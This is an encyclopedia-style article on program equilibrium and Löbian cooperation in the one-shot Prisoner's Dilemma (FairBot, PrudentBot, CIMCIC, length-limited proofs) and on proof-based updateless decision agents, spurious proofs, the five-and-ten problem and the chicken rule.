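# Program equilibrium and Löbian cooperation in updateless and functional decision theory

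## How can two programs cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once?

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before it moves. In this setting, two self-interested programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a situation where self-interest leaves everybody worse off. Some of these programs search for a mathematical proof that their opponent will cooperate. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 guarantees that two such programs will find such a proof, which is why this is called Löbian cooperation.

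Much of this work comes from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, who were developing a theory of rational choice at the same time. The best-known forms of that theory are updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Under UDT, an agent should pick the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the function it computes, wherever that function runs.

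### The case for defecting and the argument from symmetry

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and neither knows the other's choice. With the payoffs in Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, the game looks like this, with the row player's payoff first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
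| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is better either way (it "strictly dominates" cooperation), so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both players then earn 1, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

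Causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act by what it would cause, also recommends defecting. One player's move has no influence on the other's, so the probability p that the other player cooperates is the same whether the first cooperates or defects. The expected payoff is therefore 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defecting, which is higher by 1 for every value of p.

The opposing argument is that both players should cooperate because they will reason alike. Both are fully rational, both know it, and both face the same problem, so whatever one concludes, the other will conclude too. They will therefore either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Anatol Rapoport made this argument in the 1960s, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later version by J. V. Howard.

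The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He had written to twenty friends and asked each to choose once between cooperating (C) and defecting (D), with that choice applying against all nineteen others. In each pairing, both players would earn $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would therefore earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He wanted the players to assume that all of them were rational, that all would decide by reasoning alone, and that each relied on the others to rely on everyone's rationality, and so on without end. He thought a valid argument must convince every such player, so they would not need to communicate, just as two schoolchildren in different states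 who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39.

Fourteen of the twenty players defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. This was a poor test of superrational players because the letter described everyone as very bright but never said they had to rely on pure reasoning, an omission Hofstadter later regretted. Still, the result suggests that real people will rarely grant the assumption.

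Critics usually reject this argument for the reason given by Sidney Nagel, one of the twenty players: his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' as fixed, and then D is best. Hofstadter replied that the others' choices may be fixed, but the logic that produced them is now at work in you. This reply does not show that cooperating is rational. If all rational players must give the same answer, the only possible outcomes are that everyone cooperates or everyone defects. A defender of dominance can accept this and still hold that the one rational answer is D. To get to cooperation, a player has to compare the two outcomes as though he could choose between them, which he cannot do under CDT.

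The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player has to cope with opponents who reason differently and should have "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". A player who assumes that everyone thinks alike can't do either.

The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is the cleanest case for comparing the theories. Your opponent is known to reason exactly as you do, but neither choice affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory" (2017) presents it with dollar payoffs. CDT defects, for the reason already given. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it would be evidence for, so it uses the probability that the twin cooperates *given* your own move. Let q be the probability that the two moves match. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, so EDT cooperates whenever q is above three quarters. With an exact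 twin, q is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) describes the same split in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Philosophers still defend each side of both puzzles.

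### Programs that read each other

Much of the dispute concerns the assumption that both players reason alike, which neither player can check. In the 1980s Binmore, who thought cooperation in this game irrational, suggested modelling players as Turing machines, or idealised computers, that exchange their code before play begins. Each program can then compare the other's code with its own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in discussing related work by Peter Danielson, the human player's task becomes to design an agent that will do well against a variety of opponents.

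Moshe Tennenholtz named this idea "program equilibrium" in 2004. Suppose U₁(X, Y) is the first player's payoff when program X plays program Y. The pair (X, Y) is a program equilibrium if U₁(X, Y) ≥ U₁(X′, Y) for every program X′ that the first player could submit instead, and if the same holds for the second player. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Access to source code can add better outcomes, but it does not eliminate mutual defection, because two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium.

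The earliest example is a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can make this comparison because a program can contain a description of its own code, a trick programmers call quining. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees that this is possible. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one gets at most 1, and neither player has a reason to switch.

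Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with no appeal to shared rationality, but this cooperation is very fragile. Critch points out that if someone adds a comment to one copy, the programs defect against each other, even though a comment has no effect on how a program runs. An extra space has the same effect, as the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. So does writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" when the other author wrote the same rule the other way round. Two people who write their programs independently would have to agree on every character. A list of approved opponents helps a little, but then the programmer has to decide in advance which programs to trust.

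A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the result. But if the opponent has the same design, neither program ever finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a later fix in which each program has a small chance of acting without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. People associated with MIRI took a different approach and had the programs prove things about each other.

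### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can also express statements about what a program outputs or whether a statement has a proof. Write □P for the arithmetical statement that P has a proof in PA, and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

In words: if PA can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then PA can prove P itself.

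Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic (PA) to prove only truths accepts that, for every statement P, if PA proves P, then P is true (□P → P). But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. Suppose P is a false statement such as 0 = 1. If PA could prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, it could prove □P → P and therefore 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

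The proof uses the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → P ("if S has a proof, then P"). Suppose S has a proof. Then PA proves □S → P. It also proves □S, since it can check any given proof, and therefore it proves P. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □S → □P. Together with the hypothesis □P → P, this gives □S → P, which is equivalent to S. PA has now proved S, so it can also prove □S, and from □S and □S → P it gets P.

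### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though it seems that both proof searches should fail because each program's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version with a very large limit on proof length. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

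In fact they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft. Take two FairBots whose authors wrote them differently. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. FairBot 2 looks for a proof of A and cooperates if there is one, which is the first half. The second half is the same fact about FairBot 1. PA can establish both by examining the code.
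2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This puts the two halves of line 1 together.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □P → P, with "A and B" as P, so Löb's theorem applies.

PA proves both A and B, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument needs only line 1, which holds regardless of comments, spacing or programming language, so the two texts don't have to match. The programs can even use different proof systems, within limits that Barasz and colleagues set out.

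The FairBots don't get stuck waiting for each other, because each searches for a proof instead of simulating the other. Each works through a list of possible proofs that includes the five-line argument above, with a proof of Löb's theorem attached.

Mutual defection would be a consistent outcome if the programs acted on truth instead of proof, because "I cooperate exactly if you do" fits both cooperating and both defecting. With provability in the rule, line 5 establishes mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to the positive form of the rule, in which a proof of cooperation triggers cooperation. If the rule is reversed, so that a program defects if it proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates, the same reasoning shows that two copies defect against each other. Oesterheld relabels the moves A and B to show that the result doesn't depend on which action is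 cooperative. Two programs that each play A on a proof that the other plays A will both play A, even if A means "defect". The designer therefore has to choose what to search for. FairBot's code contains no payoffs, unlike agents that compare the utility of several actions.

No program can exploit FairBot either. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if PA proves only truths, the opponent does cooperate. So FairBot never gets the payoff of 0. No program can earn more than 2 against it, because FairBot defects against any program that defects, and both then get 1. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

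### PrudentBot

One weakness of FairBot is that it doesn't exploit CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot easily finds a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and earns 2. Defecting would have earned 3 at no risk, because CooperateBot's move doesn't depend on its opponent.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect that extra point. It cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these hold:

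- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot passes the test in PA but fails the test in PA+1, because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, and a sound system cannot prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3. PrudentBot still cannot be exploited, because it too cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

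PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to prove that an opponent such as FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA does not prove a certain false statement, which amounts to proving that PA is consistent. PA cannot do this, but PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom. Once PA+1 has proved that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA can verify that this proof exists, so PrudentBot only has to settle whether FairBot cooperates with it. The argument in lines 1 to 5 then works as before. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and, by the same argument, with copies of itself. A version that ran both tests in PA would no longer cooperate with itself.

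The check against a third party is essential. Barasz and colleagues showed that if a program bases its move only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour, and never considers third parties, it cannot reach mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot. They did not find a best program, and several natural definitions of "best" ran into obstacles.

### Proofs of limited length

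A FairBot that searches through all proofs may search forever when no proof exists, so nobody could submit it as a player. Critch's version, FairBot_k, considers only proofs shorter than k characters and defects if it finds none. For small k, two copies defect against each other. For large k, the five-line argument does not work as it stands, because each step adds characters and a proof that exists may not fit within the limit.

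Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a formal system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f grows fast enough. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. It follows that two FairBots cooperate if their limits on proof length are large enough, even if those limits differ. Any two other programs will also cooperate if each is sure to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other does, provided that each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

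Levine lists an explicit threshold for k as an open problem, and calls the cooperation argument that would supply it "repaired". The result itself is now well supported. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked the length-limited theory in Lean 4, software that verifies every step of a proof. For one concrete system, PA with two added symbols for the moves, they proved that DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation", their name for FairBot_k) cooperates with itself for all sufficiently large k. DupocBot is unexploitable at every k.

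They also showed that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two play each other. CupodBot is DupocBot's mirror image and cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping C and D throughout any proof in their system gives another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot cannot be exploited, so it must be the one that defects.

PrudentBot's cooperation is less certain under a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues give both of its tests the same limit k, so it has no stronger proof system to use. To confirm that another DupocBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove within k characters that a proof search of length k fails. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. If they do, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DupocBot; otherwise it defects against both. Barasz and colleagues had expected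 all their theorems to survive length limits "with the right parameters", but that remains open for this version of PrudentBot.

Duclaux and colleagues then weakened the assumption that the programs have full information. In their extended model, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which they call caution. Every program counted towards that total does cooperate, but the actual opponent may not be one of them, so a cooperating program can now be exploited. If each player can always switch to a program that makes any move the player wants but looks the same to the opponent, mutual defection is the only stable outcome in pure strategies, as in the original game.

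Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs and slightly different payoffs, and found that cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. They assumed that the short proofs PrudentBot would need do not exist, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that demanded certainty before cooperating needed full transparency.

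## How does an updateless agent choose by searching for proofs?

FairBot and PrudentBot contain no payoffs because their designers chose mutual cooperation as the outcome to search for. Updateless decision theory (UDT) instead starts with a program that has preferences and must itself work out which action serves them.

The computer engineer Wei Dai first described such a program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on LessWrong, an online forum that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that year. Yudkowsky had not yet published his own "timeless decision theory", so Dai combined ideas from the forum with some of his own to form the theory later named UDT.

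### Choosing a policy

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision program S. It knows its own source code and receives an input X, which holds all its memories and observations. If S returns Y on that input, every program that calls S with X gets Y. The choice also affects programs that instead call a subroutine S′ whose output always matches that of S. Dai treats the physical world as a large program that runs S somewhere inside it. S should therefore find every place where the world depends on its output and pick the output that leads to the best run of the whole program. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the twin's move depends on the output of S.

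S is called updateless because it keeps its original probabilities when it receives X. An ordinary agent uses an observation to discard the possible worlds that don't fit it, then does the best it can in the rest. This difference matters in counterfactual mugging. The *Timeline of decision theory* says that Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, introduced the problem in March 2009. In Dai's version, the agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

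Suppose the predictor is perfect. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. After heads, paying loses $100, but a UDT agent still pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out.

A UDT agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw S has to state the probability that the ball will be red. The policy with the best average score is to answer with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is a half at first and four ninths after one red ball is drawn. Bayes' rule gives the same answers, but S finds them by choosing a good function from histories to predictions.

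The 2009 version still chose one output at a time, for the input it had received. That fails when two copies of a program receive different inputs and earn a reward only if their outputs differ. Each copy knows that the other reasons as it does, but this doesn't tell either one which output to give. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a function f from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy as

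EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the best policy f\* and, on receiving X, returns f\*(X). Both copies do this calculation without using their inputs, so both arrive at the same f\*, for example "return A on input 1 and B on input 2".

To compare outputs, S has to know what follows logically from each of them. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies this, which left a large gap in the theory. Formal proof was a natural way to try to fill it.

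### An agent inside its own world program

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, tried it. His world is a program U that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. Somewhere inside, U calls the agent A, which can read the source code of both. A then does the following:

1. It searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "A() = a implies U() = u".
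2. It takes the largest u it has found and returns the matching action a.

The agent A observes nothing before it acts, so its policy is a single action. Everything is deterministic, and A knows the code.

In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking only the closed box and action 2 be taking both boxes. U calls A twice. The first call is the prediction, and U puts 1,000,000 in the closed box if it returns 1 and nothing otherwise. The second call is the actual choice, and U returns the total in the boxes A takes. If A() = 1, the closed box is full and U returns 1,000,000. If A() = 2, the closed box is empty and U returns the 1,000 from the other box. The proofs of these two statements are short and need no facts about how A works. A compares the two numbers and takes only the closed box.

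A will in fact return 1, so any statement that begins "if A returns 2" is true, whatever comes after it. Even so, if the proof system is sound, A cannot find a proof that two boxes yield five million. If it found one, it would take both boxes and get 1,000, which would make the theorem false. When A acts on a statement, it makes the premise true, so the payoff stated in the conclusion must be correct. This argument does not rule out theorems that make a good action look bad, and such misleading proofs turned out to be a serious problem.

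The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy works the same way. U calls A for both players, so A can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and it cooperates. Against a program that always cooperates, A proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3, so it defects. PrudentBot needed a separate test involving a third party to gain that extra point, but the UDT agent only has to compare the two payoffs. Against a program that always defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so A defects again.

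### An opponent that is not a copy

The opponent's code doesn't have to match the agent's. If U calls a different program that provably returns the same value as A, the agent can use that proof and reason as before. The agent has difficulty when it has no such proof.

Suppose the opponent B is also a proof-based UDT agent, but written by a different author. To show that cooperating yields 2, A has to prove that B cooperates if A does. B cooperates only if cooperating has the highest payoff among the theorems B finds. So A has to rule out B finding a theorem such as "if I defect, I get 100,000" and defecting because of it. No such theorem exists if B's proof system is sound, but PA cannot prove even its own consistency, so A cannot simply assume that B won't find one. Slepnev warned in 2010 that his method explained only how an agent can reason about its own alternatives, and that it would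 fail badly if one agent applied it to another.

He had more success with a simpler design in *AI cooperation in practice*, also from 2010. Two programs each look for a proof that both will return the same value. Each returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it doesn't. The programs can have different code and different limits on proof length. A proof that the outputs are equal would make both programs return 1, which would make the outputs equal. By Löb's theorem, both therefore return 1. If one of these programs faces an opponent that always returns 0, no proof of equality can exist, because finding one would make the program return 1 and the outputs would differ. The program therefore returns 0 as well.

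A more recent program, CIMCIC, comes closer to the agent's own question, "what happens if I cooperate?" Its name, from Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". In the version for PA in Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), CIMCIC cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.

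One might expect two of these programs to reach a standoff, with each ready to move only if the other will. Take two CIMCICs with different code, and let A and B now stand for "the first cooperates" and "the second cooperates". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □(A → B) → A, and □(B → A) → B. These are the two programs' rules.
2. □(A ∧ B) → □(A → B) ∧ □(B → A). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can turn it into a proof of either conditional in a few more lines.
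3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore cooperate. If they are exact copies, the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem, because A and B are the same statement and each program only has to prove "if A, then A".

CIMCIC defects against a program that always defects. PA proves that the opponent defects, so "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" is equivalent to "I do not cooperate". If PA proved this statement, CIMCIC would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement false. So there is no proof, and CIMCIC defects. More generally, no opponent can exploit CIMCIC. It cooperates only if it has proved the conditional, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent does too.

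DIMCID uses the reverse rule. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on proof length, it defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because a conditional with a false premise is true, and DIMCID would then defect. So "if there is a proof that DIMCID defects, it defects" is itself provable, and by Löb's theorem DIMCID provably defects. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does. It doesn't apply to CIMCIC, because a proof that CIMCIC defects would make it cooperate.

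### Favouring one outcome or comparing them all

CIMCIC resembles a UDT agent in that its test mentions its own action, but it checks only what happens if it cooperates, not what happens if it defects. PA easily proves that a program that always cooperates will cooperate, so CIMCIC cooperates with it and gets a payoff of 2, while the UDT agent defects and gets 3.

| Opponent | FairBot | CIMCIC | Proof-based UDT agent |
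|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Program that always cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Program that always defects | defects | defects | defects |
| Same design, different code | cooperates | cooperates | no general result |

The last two columns differ because the programs need different numbers of proofs. FairBot and CIMCIC each act on a single proof that favours the outcome their designers chose. Nothing else they might prove can change their move, so other programs can reason about them easily. A UDT agent has to assign a value to every action and compare the values, so its opponent must predict the result of the whole comparison.

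Slepnev and Nesov had identified this problem by January 2012, while discussing games in the comments on Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The model removed the limit on proof length by giving the agent an imaginary device that can always determine whether a proof exists. It also included the chicken rule, a safeguard against misleading proofs. Slepnev and Nesov considered games between identical agents with identical payoffs trivial. Non-identical algorithms seemed "moderately difficult", and the candidate solutions, including Löbian cooperation, worked only because they favoured one outcome from the start. They had "no foothold at all" for unequal payoffs.

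A follow-up post in February 2012, *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, worked out the easiest case in detail. Its agent cooperates if PA proves that cooperating gives some payoff a, that defecting gives some payoff b, and that a is greater than b. Otherwise it defects, unless the chicken rule applies. Two instances that differ only in their player number cooperate in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. The first proof used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev suspected that it wasn't needed, and the post's author later found a proof without it. These agents compare payoffs, but they still use the same formula, which is not computable. The post lists the game with unequal payoffs as an open question.

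Later work made much more progress on non-identical programs, nearly all of it with one-sided searches. Barasz and colleagues had already shown that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, and Critch, Dennis and Russell showed the same for FairBot and CIMCIC. Oesterheld then showed it for PrudentBot and CIMCIC, and added a program that uses no proofs, ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. With a suitable ε and a slightly relaxed PrudentBot, any two of these four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium. Designers can therefore use quite different methods and still cooperate, provided they all aim for cooperation.

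Oesterheld sets aside limits on proof length. Critch, Dennis and Russell include them, and prove that CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with DupocBot when the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues confirm both results for their own proof system. It is still unknown whether CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot under such a limit, because that depends on the same unknown short proofs as PrudentBot's cooperation with itself. The outcome of CIMCIC against CupodBot, DupocBot's mirror image, is also unknown.

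An agent that compares actions can handle some opponents that are not copies of it. It can handle ε-grounded FairBot, for example, because that program calls the agent's own code. With the payoffs used here, cooperating against ε-grounded FairBot yields 2, while defecting yields 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε, on average. A UDT agent that can prove this will cooperate whenever ε is below a half. Opponents that also compare actions are harder to handle.

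Proof-based programs can also cooperate in games with unequal payoffs, provided someone has already picked the outcome they should reach. Alex Mennen (2017), in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, studied such programs for arbitrary games, including programs that can randomise their moves. His construction starts from an equilibrium in which each player submits one program, and another outcome that is better for at least one player and worse for none. Each new program plays its part in the better outcome if it proves that all the others will play theirs, and otherwise does what the original program would have done. By Löb's theorem, the new programs all reach the better outcome, and no player gains by submitting a different program.

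The construction works however unequal the players' payoffs are, but it takes the better outcome as given. Several outcomes may improve on the original equilibrium, and the players may rank them differently. If two designers build different outcomes into their programs, neither program will find the proof it searches for, and both will normally fall back on the original equilibrium.

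## Why can a valid proof lead such an agent to the wrong action?

If its proof system is sound, a proof-based UDT agent correctly predicts the utility of the action it takes, but it can be misled about the other actions. If the agent does not do a, then "if I do a, utility is u" is true for every u, because its condition is false. A spurious proof is a valid proof of a conditional that is true only for this reason, and it can make the best action look worthless.

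### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents with code. An agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The world program U returns 5 if A takes the five and 10 if A takes the ten. A knows its own source code and U's, and spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

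This looks safe, but if the search is long enough, A takes the five. Let S be the statement "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □S → A takes 5. If S has a proof, A finds it and acts on it, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. A takes 5 → S. The first half of S describes how U works. The second half is true because A does not take 10.
3. □S → S. This chains line 1 to line 2.
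4. S, by Löb's theorem.

So a proof of S exists, A finds it, and A takes the five. PA has proved nothing false, and a longer proof search would not correct A's mistake. DIMCID defects against every opponent for the same reason.

Line 1 holds because Demski and Garrabrant's agent has a lopsided rule, which they admit is a slight cheat. A takes the five once it finds a proof favouring it, but keeps searching if it finds a proof favouring the ten. Suppose instead that A acts on the first proof it finds that values both actions. A short natural proof, which follows directly from U's code, shows that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10. If A finds that proof first, it takes the ten and line 1 is false. Under this rule, the trap works only if A acts on S before finding the natural proof and PA can prove that it does.

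The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes this objection. To know that it will reach S first, the agent has to rule out an earlier proof that favours the ten, and it cannot assume that its system is consistent. If its designer has told it to look only for S, line 1 is fine, but then the agent unsurprisingly ends up with $5. A reply to the post grants that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable" and that people usually have to alter an algorithm to produce it. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives another reason why the step from "a proof exists" to "A will find it" can't always work. If PA could always take that step, the same argument would also prove that A takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

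### A biased proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein, later a MIRI researcher, was the first to warn that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, gave a working example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent first checks a proof supplied by a separate program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a yields utility u while any other action yields at most u, the agent takes a. Otherwise, it tries to solve the problem itself. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10.

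Q searches for a proof of the statement X, "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If X has a proof, Q finds it and gives it to the agent, which takes action 1. X is then true, because its claim about other actions holds vacuously when the agent doesn't take them. PA can verify all this, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

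Q gives the agent only valid proofs, and the agent checks each one. Nesov pointed out that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that this "motivated skepticism" is enough to make the spurious proof's conclusion true.

A designer could also build a bad searcher by accident. Suppose the world performs a long computation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof has to follow that computation, but the spurious proof concerns a branch that never runs, so it can skip the computation. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. Slepnev didn't know whether someone could write a world that reliably fools an agent with an ordinary search, without Q to supply proofs. He found gaps in several attempts by another commenter.

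Some agents that use proofs avoid this problem. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, considers an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. The agent relies only on a theorem about the action it takes, so the theorem can't be vacuously true. FairBot and CIMCIC are safe for much the same reason. The problem arises when an agent compares actions, even if it keeps a fallback option unless it can prove that another option is better. If the fallback is to take the ten, such an agent can prove that taking the ten yields 1 and switch to the five.

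### Playing chicken with the universe

In April 2011 Nesov had already found a remedy, the chicken rule, which tells an agent to take at once any action that it proves it will not take. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses it together with a provability oracle, the imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. The agent A proceeds as follows:

1. If PA proves that A does not take some action a, take a.
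2. Otherwise, find for each action a a utility u such that PA proves "if A takes a, utility is u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, two lemmas show that A takes only the closed box. First, PA proves the right values, 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, as it did for Slepnev's earlier agent. Second, PA proves no other values. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields 42. This would contradict the value of 1,000,000, so PA would prove that A does not take one box. By the chicken rule, A would then take one box, and PA would have proved something false, which cannot happen if PA is sound. A therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

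The same reasoning resolves the five-and-ten problem. A proof that the ten yields 0, together with the natural proof, would show that A doesn't take the ten, and A would respond by taking it.

The argument assumes that PA is sound. PA can't prove its own soundness, so it can't prove the second lemma. The argument also assumes the oracle, which no computer can implement, because no program can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. With the oracle, the agent needs no limit on proof length, and the order of its search doesn't matter. The agent's code still fully determines its actions, but PA can't prove which action it will take.

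### Is the rule necessary?

Benson-Tilsen studied agents that have the oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, the agent asks the oracle about the possible utilities, in an order that proofs in PA can use, and records the first one for which PA has a proof. In the agents' worlds, utility depends only on the action taken, and PA can prove the true utility of each action.

In such a world the agent records either an action's true utility or the first utility it asks about. If PA proves any false utility for an action, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. Every utility for that action is then provable, so the agent records the first one it asks about. Benson-Tilsen could calculate what the agent does from these two possible values for each action.

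Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the agent first checks whether PA proves that taking the five yields 5 and whether it proves that taking the ten yields 0. The agent will record 5 for the five. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent records 0 for the ten and so doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent takes the five. If it had first checked whether taking the ten yields 10, it would have taken the ten.

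A search order guarantees the best action in all these worlds only if it starts with the highest possible utility for every action, or with a symbol that ranks above every utility. This amounts to playing chicken, because if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent records the top value for that action and so has a reason to take it.

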